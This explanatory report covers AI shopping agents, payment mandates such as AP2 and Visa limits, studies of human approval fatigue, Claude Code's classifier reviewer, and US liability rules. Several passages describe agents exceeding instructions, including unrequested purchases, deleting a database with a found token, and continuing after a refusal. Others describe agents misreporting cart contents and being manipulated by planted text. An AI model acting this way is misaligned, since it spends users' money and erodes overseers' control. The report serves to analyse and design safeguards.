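OpenAI intends to let people stop approving every purchase. Steele quotes the company as expecting that users will "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting limits such as a maximum amount, a category of goods or a time period. Users would still pass a biometric check, but only when they set the limits, before knowing what the agent would buy. Category limits could let through purchases outside the category if they rely on merchant codes, as OnePay's do.

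### Limits attached to a card number

An ordinary card number works at almost any shop until the card expires or the bank cancels it, so giving one to an agent is much like sharing a password. A token stands in for the real number, and the card network keeps a private record of which card each token represents and passes the charge to that card's bank. If a thief steals the token from a shop, the householder can cancel it and keep the card. A virtual card is similar, but the bank or card company issues an additional card number, often with its own spending limit.

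A substitute number alone doesn't restrict what an agent buys. Without other conditions, it could pay for a $3,000 television as easily as for milk. The network or the bank has to check each charge against limits on the merchant, the amount and the date. For the groceries, it could accept a charge only if all of these were true:

- the merchant is the householder's grocer
- this week's spending + the new charge ≤ $150
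- the token has not expired

If the agent had already spent $90 that week, the network would refuse a $70 order, whatever the agent had read or forgotten.

Visa announced controls of this kind in June 2026, when it said it was connecting its payment network to ChatGPT. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) says they include spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that users would set the limits themselves, while Visa would handle fraud detection and refunds. Visa and OpenAI hadn't yet decided what users would see. Wallet's first release was more cautious, requiring approval for every purchase.

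Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. Visa can enforce the price limit and a list of approved shops. But like other card limits, these don't restrict what is bought, so a $140 kettle from an approved shop would go through.

### The mandates in AP2

AP2 is designed to send more of the user's request with the payment. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Early descriptions of AP2 had three mandates, for intent, cart and payment. Version 0.2 differs from those descriptions, as noted in the documentation for FARIGATE, a product that checks mandates.

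AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* now defines two types of mandate. The agent gives the shop a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent buys. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the card network, the shop's payment processor and the credential provider (the wallet or other company that holds the user's card details).

Both types can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, such as a maximum price. A closed mandate authorizes a specific basket at a specific price.

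The mandates rely on digital signatures. Someone signs a record with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the record hasn't changed since.

| Signed record | Whose key signs it | What others can verify |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout (basket and price) | The shop's | The shop offered these goods at this price |
| Open mandates | The user's, or the agent maker's | The conditions, and which agent may use them |
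| Closed mandates, user present | The user's, or the agent maker's | Approval of this basket and this payment |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent's | The permitted agent chose this basket, and it meets the conditions |
| Receipts | The shop's and its payment processor's | Whether the purchase and the payment succeeded |

The agent maker's key appears in the table because AP2 allows two ways of recording consent. In one, the user approves the purchase with a digital credential, perhaps in a bank's app or a phone wallet, which signs the mandates with the user's own key. In the other, the agent's maker collects the user's consent and signs with its own key. This is simpler to build, but the signature shows only that the maker vouches for the user's consent. Each shop also has to decide which makers it trusts.

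A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, links the two mandates:

hash in the Checkout Mandate = hash in the Payment Mandate = H(the shop's signed checkout)

If anyone alters an item or a price, the hash of the checkout no longer matches. The hash also lets the card network confirm that a payment belongs to a particular basket without seeing its contents.

The documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a possible attacker. The user therefore has to approve mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen run by software with no language model. The screen could be part of the phone, a bank's app or a separate part of the agent maker's app.

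### Buying with and without the user present

When the user is present, an AP2 purchase looks much like one through Wallet. The agent fills a basket and the shop signs the checkout. The trusted surface then shows the user the details, checks their identity and signs the closed mandates. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token. Before taking payment, the shop confirms that the Checkout Mandate matches its basket.

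When the user is absent, they have to approve the conditions beforehand. One of the documentation's examples is an agent that waits to buy a pair of shoes until they cost less than $100:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts open mandates.
2. The trusted surface shows them to the user, checks the user's identity and signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use them.
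3. The price falls to $95 a few days later. The agent goes to the checkout, and the shop signs the basket.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones.
5. The credential provider checks the payment conditions, and the shop checks the conditions on the goods. Either one can stop the purchase.

A condition that the shop doesn't recognize counts as failed. The shop can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket themselves. This is a good default because it prevents shops from ignoring a limit they haven't programmed.

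The protection against using an open mandate twice is weaker. The agent's software must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and the language model must not control this step. Credential providers and card networks "may" reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Requiring it would be safer, since the mandates are supposed to constrain the agent's own software.

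Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared that they support them.

### The weekly groceries as a mandate

The householder wants the agent to buy up to $150 of food a week from one grocer, for delivery to their home. Suppose they also want the permission to end after 12 weeks. Version 0.2 can express some of these rules directly.

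| The householder's rule | How version 0.2 handles it |
|---|---|
| Only this grocer | A list of allowed merchants and payees |
| Up to $150 a week | A $150 maximum per payment, with weekly recurrence |
| End after 12 weeks | A maximum of 12 payments |
| Food, but no gift cards | A list of every acceptable product |
| Deliver only to the home address | No standard condition |
| Choose ripe avocados | No standard condition |

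The $150 rule works only if the agent orders once a week, because under weekly recurrence the credential provider would refuse a second order three days later, however small. AP2 also has a budget condition, but it limits total spending over the life of the mandate rather than each week. For 12 weeks, the householder would set it at $1,800.

If the list of products has two cartons of milk, with either of two brands acceptable, and one box of eggs, the basket must contain exactly those quantities and nothing else. If the agent added a gift card, the basket would fail the check, whereas a prepaid card or spending limit couldn't detect the addition. But the whole order would also fail if the grocer had run out of those eggs and the householder hadn't listed a substitute.

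A product list also can't cover several checkouts, so the householder would have to approve a new list each week. They would apparently need a new Payment Mandate each week too, because an open Payment Mandate must refer to its Checkout Mandate. The weekly recurrence would then have no effect.

They could leave out the product list and authorize anything the grocer sells, up to $150 a week, but that would allow gift cards again. It is also unclear whether a standing permission is possible, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tells agents not to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed. That rule is hard to reconcile with a condition for recurring payments.

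The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, so $150 is 15000, but one of its examples writes an amount as 100.50. If a payment company's software read 15000 as dollars, it would approve a $15,000 grocery order.

For now, the most practical arrangement would be for the householder to approve a list every Sunday and let the agent order when a delivery slot opens. The mandates in AP2's examples expire after an hour, which may be too short, but the householder could set theirs to last a day.

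### A $5,000 holiday that goes wrong

Product lists suit groceries better than purchases that involve judgment. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a parent who asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The parent authorized every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

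Suppose the flights cost $2,600 and the hotel $1,900. The $4,500 total is within the budget, so a card limit would allow both payments, as would an AP2 mandate with the same budget. AP2's date condition controls when the payment happens, not when the family travels.

The parent could list the exact flights as the only acceptable products. This would prevent the mistake about the weekend, but the parent would first have to choose the flights, which is the job they gave the agent.

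One of the examples in AP2's documentation has the same problem. A user asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, with seats close to the main stage. A payment condition can enforce the $1,000 limit, but none of the standard conditions in version 0.2 covers how close the seats are.

Signatures can show that the parent, or a company vouching for the parent, approved certain conditions, that a particular agent used those conditions, and that nobody altered the basket afterward. This is useful evidence, though as Luitel notes, AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss. Signatures can't show that the agent understood the request, or that it chose the hotel because it suited the family rather than because someone was paying for bookings.

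Signed proof of what the user wanted only partly addresses the risk of an agent "hallucinating" a purchase, despite the documentation's claim, because the agent drafts the mandate. If it has misunderstood which weekend the parent meant, it can put the wrong dates in the draft, and the parent may sign it. The trusted surface gives the parent a chance to notice the mistake, but it displays the agent's version of the request. AP2 does reliably limit the damage if everyone performs the required checks, so the family might lose $5,000 but not $50,000.

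### Richer conditions and what they cost

Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they would accept, and the situations in which the agent has to ask. One suggested rule is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That rule could well have saved the holiday, because the agent would have had to ask before paying for the flights, and the parent might then have noticed the date.

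AP2 lets anyone add a condition by giving it a unique name, a set of fields and an exact method of evaluation. A rule about refunds could work if airlines stated their refund terms in a form software can read. "Near the beach" could become "within one kilometer of the beach", but someone has to supply the distance, and hotels have an incentive to understate it. Nobody can write an exact test for "somewhere the children will enjoy", so it can't be an AP2 condition.

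New conditions also limit where an agent can buy without help, because shops must treat a condition they don't recognize as failed. If only three airlines supported a refund rule, the agent could buy only from those three, and the parent would have to approve tickets from any other. This should improve as more companies adopt the common conditions, but unusual ones may never be widely supported.

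Escalation rules take up the user's time. Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button", and expects users to approve the original instruction instead of each purchase. That seems right for concert tickets that sell out in minutes. It is less convincing for a holiday, where a parent could review two or three bookings in a few minutes and has a lot to lose from a mistake. Requiring approval only for large or irreversible purchases is a reasonable compromise, provided that people read the requests.

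A detailed mandate can also reveal too much. AP2 lets the agent disclose only the conditions relevant to a purchase, so a shoe shop needn't learn which other shops the user would accept. The maximum price is harder to hide. In one example, the shoes cost $199 and the Payment Mandate allows up to $200. The shop's payment processor receives that mandate, and a shop may do its own processing. Such a shop would see the limit only after signing the price, but it could remember the limit for the customer's next purchase.

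The conditions in a mandate can't make an agent act in the user's interest. Constantin cites CNBC's reporting that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now. But Instant Checkout, OpenAI's previous attempt at shopping in ChatGPT, charged merchants 4% before the company retired it in March 2026, Ortutay and Sweet report. A 4% fee on a $1,900 hotel booking would be $76, and an agent could favor a hotel that paid it without breaking the parent's conditions.

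Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for agents, modeled on the rules that make financial advisers disclose conflicts and act in their clients' interests. Disclosure would be fairly easy, but checking that an agent chose in the user's interest would be harder, because an auditor would need to know which hotels it had rejected and why. Those records would include a lot of private information about the family.

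### Who should hold the limit

An agent's maker, a card network and a shop can each enforce a limit, but they have different information about the purchase.

| | Agent's maker | Card network | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Approval in ChatGPT Wallet | Visa's spending limits and approved merchants | Walmart's spending limits |
| What it can normally see | The user's request and the basket | The shop, the amount and the time | The basket and the delivery address |
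| What it can best prevent | Purchases that don't fit the request | Overspending across several shops | Forbidden products or a new address |
| Where the limit applies | Purchases through the maker's wallet | Every shop that accepts the card | One shop |
| Main weakness | Its software may misread the request | It can't see what the agent is buying | It doesn't know what the agent spends elsewhere |

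The card network or the bank that issued the card is the best place to limit total spending. If the householder set a $150 weekly limit at each of three grocers, the agent could spend $450 a week, whereas a $150 weekly limit on the card would cover all three. A limit on the card also still applies if the agent maker's software is faulty.

The shop can more easily control what is bought and where it is delivered. It could refuse gift cards with one rule, while an AP2 mandate would have to list every food the householder might want. However, a shop profits from larger orders, so it may be slow to offer strict limits.

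The agent's maker is the only one of the three that normally has the original request, so it is in the best position to catch a booking for the wrong weekend. But if the maker checks the booking with the same model that made it, the model may repeat its mistake. The maker could instead use ordinary software to compare the dates in the parent's message with those on the ticket, and check with the parent when they differ.

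AP2 can connect these limits by giving the shop and the payment companies conditions from the same approved request. Until shops widely support it, a householder could set a weekly limit on a separate card and approve each basket. The householder would also need to make sure the agent has no other way to pay, either by deleting any card saved in the grocery account or by having the agent check out as a guest.

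## How well people review an agent's requests

A shop can hold a basket until the householder approves it, but the householder may approve it without reading what is in it. Much of the evidence on how carefully people review an agent's requests comes from programming, where people already use agents heavily. A coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, far more often than a grocery agent needs to, and its requests are harder to understand. The programming figures are therefore only a rough guide to how carefully a household would review one basket a week.

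### From approver to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents into five levels by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator does most of the work and calls on the agent for help. At the other end, an approver answers the agent's requests, and an observer mostly watches. The essay treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action.

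In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default to approve every file change and every command it ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7.

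A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.8% of requests. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. They may prefer another approach, but they have evidently read the plan.

Many users also turn off approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when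 something goes wrong.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, cautions that some people may just be changing a default they never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people who keep approving requests may be tired or under pressure to finish. Researchers call this approval fatigue.

Standing permissions can be much broader than they look. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run almost any command. Most of these rules named a programming language such as Python, which sounds like a limit, but a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A householder could make the same mistake by choosing "Always allow this store" if the store also sells gift cards.

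*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### What reviewers miss

Anthropic's August post also reports an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

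Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, and testers may care less about a vendor's test environment than about their own computers. Even so, reviewers who caught three times as many of the commands would still have missed most of them.

The study closest to the household's situation reported better results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond what the tasks required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. The assistant made all its requests in plain language.

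The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They spent about eight seconds on each request. Thirty of them approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler might welcome the call. But 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

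People also miss errors when they review an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies. In the first, 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that controls a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

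Another participant was ordering pizza with side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the restaurant's page showed only two. An approval screen for groceries should therefore show the basket from the shop's records, not from the agent's summary.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake caused a visible test failure, participants readily identified it. When the faulty code passed the tests, they found and fixed the problem in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. So a householder who feels sure about an order may be no more likely to have checked it properly.

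These problems are older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study which found that few people paid attention to or understood the permissions an app listed before installation. It also cites a 2013 study which found that the effectiveness of security warnings depended strongly on their design.

### What a request should show

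Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of an approval request matters. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user told an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copied the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv" and asked to send it. The recipient and file name both looked fine, so a reviewer could recognize the problem only by knowing the original instruction and where the file's contents came from.

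Each participant used one of four designs:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
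| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from stating the consequence is less certain, because the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, far more than anyone should encounter in ordinary use, so these reviewers had more reason than usual to stay alert.

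For the weekly shop, the equivalent would be a screen showing the householder's own words, "food for the week, up to $150", above the basket. Any gift cards the agent had added would appear directly below an instruction to buy food.

More explanation can also mislead reviewers. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent appeared to have met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy was about the same as with the old display, 77% against 73%. Their average confidence when they wrongly accepted an answer was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6. The check marks followed the agent's account of its work, even when that account was wrong.

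Interrupting people helps them somewhat to spot a compromised agent, but most still miss it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% realized something was wrong. The share rose to 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that stopped the work when the agent's output looked suspicious.

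### How many harmful requests get through

A simple formula shows how the number of requests and the quality of review combine:

missed harmful requests = requests × harmful share × share not caught

Suppose an agent makes 1,200 requests a month, one in 500 is harmful, and the householder catches 60% of the harmful ones. The householder would then miss about one harmful request a month (1,200 × 1/500 × 0.4 = 0.96). These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured the harmful share for household agents, and 60% is close to what Yan's participants managed in a short session.

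The catch rate probably wouldn't stay at 60%. At 40 requests a day, the householder would see a harmful one about every 12 days, and pressing "approve" without reading the requests in between would save time and do no harm. The best design in Hossain's study also took 33 seconds per decision, or about 11 hours a month for 1,200 requests. Few people would spend that long supervising software meant to save them time. If the catch rate fell to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, about two harmful requests would get through each month.

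Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that attention can fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Removing harmless requests reduces how many harmful ones get through only if people then review each remaining request better. In this example, there are 2.4 harmful requests a month regardless of how many harmless ones there are. A filter that also hides some harmful requests from reviewers can cancel out the gain.

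| Illustrative case | Requests shown each month | Share of shown harmful requests caught | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about everything | 1,200 | 60% | 0.96 |
| The same, but the householder stops reading carefully | 1,200 | 13.6% | 2.07 |
| The agent asks only about the riskiest requests | 60 | 60% | 0.96 |
| The same, and the householder reads more carefully | 60 | 80% | 0.48 |
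| The same, but one harmful request in five falls below the threshold | 60 | 80% | 0.86 |

The formula also counts every harmful request equally, although a payment to a fraudster may do more harm than an unwanted carton of milk. Spending caps and fixed payees reduce the damage from harmful requests that people miss.

### Asking less often

A service can ask the user for approval only when an action exceeds a threshold, such as a price or a level of risk. The evidence that this makes people more careful is weak. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the assistant's 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that overreached, no better than people who had to review every action.

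The screened requests used the same wording as the others. People might review them better if the service explained why it was asking. For example, "This order includes a $100 gift card, which you haven't bought before" gives a householder more to consider than another request to approve groceries.

People may also misjudge which tasks need checking. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), many participants thought filling a shopping cart was too simple to need much checking, although agents often got it wrong.

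Letting users write rules in advance did worst in Yan's study. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they had to make those decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of the group later than the other participants, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but the rules didn't make these people stricter.

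*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" rules reduce interruptions but silently widen what an agent may do. A rule should therefore name a store, an amount and an end date, so that accepting it doesn't open an undisclosed period for further purchases, as in the FTC's app-store cases.

Plan approval replaces many small questions with one larger one. A householder could approve "find a new appointment on a weekday morning, then swap it for the old one" instead of approving every click on the clinic's website. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage with plans, but a sensible plan can give them false confidence. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plans for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions, then supervised the steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues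 cite the study as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

Approving a plan also doesn't bind the agent to it, so the clinic's portal would have to refuse any step outside the plan.

Batching groups several steps into one review. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people monitor simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. They compared one check at the end with a few checks along the way, timed to balance the effort of checking against the effort of redoing work. The intermediate checks cut total time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider.

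Intermediate checks cut repair time by about 29% when the agent's error came early, but increased it slightly when the error came late. The study measured only time spent repairing mistakes, so it doesn't show that people would catch more fraudulent payments this way. For groceries, a sensible way to batch reviews is to check the whole basket once before payment. Reviewing a week's orders on Sunday would be too late to stop any of them.

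Refusals need as much care as approvals. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then continued another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. If a householder refuses a $90 coffee machine, the shop should also apply that refusal to the same machine from other sellers until the householder says otherwise.

### Delays and undo periods

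An approver has to recognize a bad action from its description, before it happens. An undo period gives the householder a second chance to catch the mistake, after a confirmation email or an unfamiliar charge has made it easier to see. This fits Dissanayake and colleagues' findings on visible failures, but none of these experiments tested an undo period directly. An undo period would probably work best with a prominent notice of what the agent did and a button to reverse it.

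Undo would help with some of the overreach in Yan's study, but not all of it. A trash folder could keep the deleted timesheet for 30 days, and an airport lounge could refund an unused pass. Deleting a public post an hour later is only a partial remedy, because a burglar may already have read that the user is away. Nothing can undo the assistant's reading of private messages, although a service can limit what the assistant does with them afterward.

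Actions that nobody can reverse need a delay before they take effect, like Railway's 48-hour wait before deletions. The householder has to respond only if something is wrong. But a delay protects only people who notice the pending action in time, and it doesn't suit purchases that have to go through within minutes.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone and require stronger confirmation when it can't. A service could go further and let agents take actions that cost little and can be undone without asking. The householder could then concentrate on the few requests where a mistake would have lasting effects.

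### Automated reviewers

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue by having software do most of the reviewing. In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier checks each potentially risky action before Claude Code carries it out. A fast first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Auto mode began replacing manual approval as the default for new sessions on several consumer and team plans on August 14, 2026.

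The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the web pages and files the agent has read, so that text planted in them can't reach the classifier. This partly answers the worry that a forged electricity bill would fool two AI agents as easily as one. But the classifier can't check where an account number came from. Its only reason to refuse the payment would be that the householder had never mentioned that account, which could also lead it to block a genuine new supplier.

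In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the total to 943.

It did less well on mistakes that real agents had made. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which agents used by Anthropic's staff had gone further than the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A household reviewer would face the same difficulty in deciding whether "Sort out my appointment" permits the agent to accept a different doctor.

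False alarms seem manageable. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would be about five a month for an agent that made 1,200 requests a month. If it also caught 89% of harmful requests, about one would get through every four months. But both figures come from programming tasks, and a grocery order or a message to a clinic could be easier or harder to judge.

Anthropic describes the classifier as a clear improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully. The August post still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. A household could divide the work similarly, with software screening routine steps and the householder approving a new payee, a new delivery address or a large purchase. Wallet already requires a person to approve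 each purchase with a fingerprint, though the fingerprint can't show whether they read the basket.

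## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions

If someone tells an AI agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one for $28 anyway, the simplest remedy is to return the shirt, which many shops would accept. The law matters more when a shop refuses a return, or when the mistake is a nonrefundable flight or a $40,000 bank transfer.

US law has no single rule for these cases. Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the payment came from a bank account or was charged to a credit card. The main rules predate today's agents, so lawyers can only predict how courts will apply them.

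### What each company can prove

None of the three companies involved has a record that settles the dispute, as Luitel points out.

| Company | What it can prove | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | An order arrived through the householder's account with a valid credential | The instruction not to buy |
| The agent's maker | What the householder asked for | How the shop and the payment service recorded the same purchase |
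| The payment service | The amount, the payee and the time | Whether the householder wanted the shirt |

Even matching the shop's records with the payment service's takes work. The shop may know who made the agent but not which agent placed the order, and the payment service may identify the same customer by a different label.

The householder's best evidence is the instruction, and the agent's maker holds it. AP2's signed records could carry the limits to the other two companies, but Luitel notes that AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep those records. If a maker deleted conversations after 30 days, the evidence could disappear before the householder's deadline to dispute the charge. Saving a copy of the instruction is a sensible precaution.

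### Bank transfers and debit cards

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit. The consumer's loss is then usually limited to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of it, and to $500 if they take longer. They can lose more if they don't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized.

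Unless an exception applies, the shirt seems to qualify, because the householder gave no authority to buy it and gets no benefit if they send it back. The rule makes an exception for transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of access to the account. The official commentary's example is a family member or co-worker who receives a card and goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

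A householder who lent a debit card to their son with the same instruction about the shirt would therefore have to pay. Whether the exception covers an AI agent is an open question, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. A court could read the shirt purchase in at least three ways:

- The householder initiated the payment, using the agent as a tool. Since no other person was involved, the payment doesn't fit the definition of an unauthorized transfer.
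- The agent's maker initiated it. The maker is an organization, so it counts as a person, but the exception applies if the householder gave it the card or password.
- Nobody initiated it. This also fails the definition, which requires a person other than the consumer.

A householder who handed over the bank password could lose under all three. They would have a better case under the second if the agent had paid with a credential they never gave it. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database found its token in an unrelated file, and a shopping agent might find a card number in an old email. The agent's maker would then have used an access device that the householder hadn't furnished.

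Fraud makes the distinctions odder still, because the same loss may be treated differently depending on what the agent is tricked into doing. If a forged electricity bill tricks the agent into revealing the bank password and the fraudster uses it, the transfer looks unauthorized, because the commentary protects consumers when a thief obtains their access device by fraud. If the same bill tricks the agent into sending the money itself, the bank can argue that the payment came from the householder.

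The exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank, so a consumer who stops using an agent should tell the bank as well as delete the app.

### Credit cards

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But use counts as unauthorized only if the person using the card lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so a cardholder can be liable for a purchase they forbade if they made it look as though that person had permission.

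*Martin v. American Express*, decided by an Alabama court in the 1970s, is a close human parallel. Martin lent his card to a business associate and, by his account, allowed him to charge up to $500. The bill came to about $5,300. Martin said he had written to American Express beforehand, asking it not to let the charges exceed $1,000. The court still held him liable because he had voluntarily given the other man the card. A spending limit typed to an AI agent is weaker than Martin's letter, since the card company never sees it.

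Cardholders can also dispute a charge as a billing error, whether or not the agent had authority to buy, if they or someone they designated didn't accept the goods or didn't receive them as agreed. A householder who refuses the parcel could argue that they never accepted the shirt. The shop might reply that the agent accepted it for them, or that a buyer can't reject goods that match the order. The outcome would depend on state law.

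The householder has to write to the card company within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge. The company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. The householder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

Cardholders can also raise some complaints about a shop with the card company, but usually only for purchases above $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of home. A $28 shirt is too cheap to qualify, and the shop that sold it may have done nothing wrong.

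Regulation E has no equivalent rule about goods the buyer didn't accept. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase. A credit card with a low limit is therefore a better choice for an agent than a debit card on the main account. The buyer may also get a refund under the card networks' own dispute rules, often at the shop's expense, without anyone deciding what the law requires.

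### Whether software can be an agent in law

The law of agency determines when one person's acts bind another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

A human assistant has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. The assistant has apparent authority to buy from a shop if the shop reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the assistant is allowed to.

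If a householder tells an assistant to find a shirt but not buy it, the assistant has no actual authority to buy it. But if the same assistant has ordered from the shop every week on the householder's account, the shop can reasonably assume that this order is authorized too. The householder must then pay the shop, but can claim the money back from the assistant for disobeying.

This second claim disappears when the assistant is software. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that US law can't hold an AI agent responsible. The householder would have to pursue the maker, whose terms may assign the loss to the householder. Google's terms for its browsing agent already assign users the loss from unexpected purchases.

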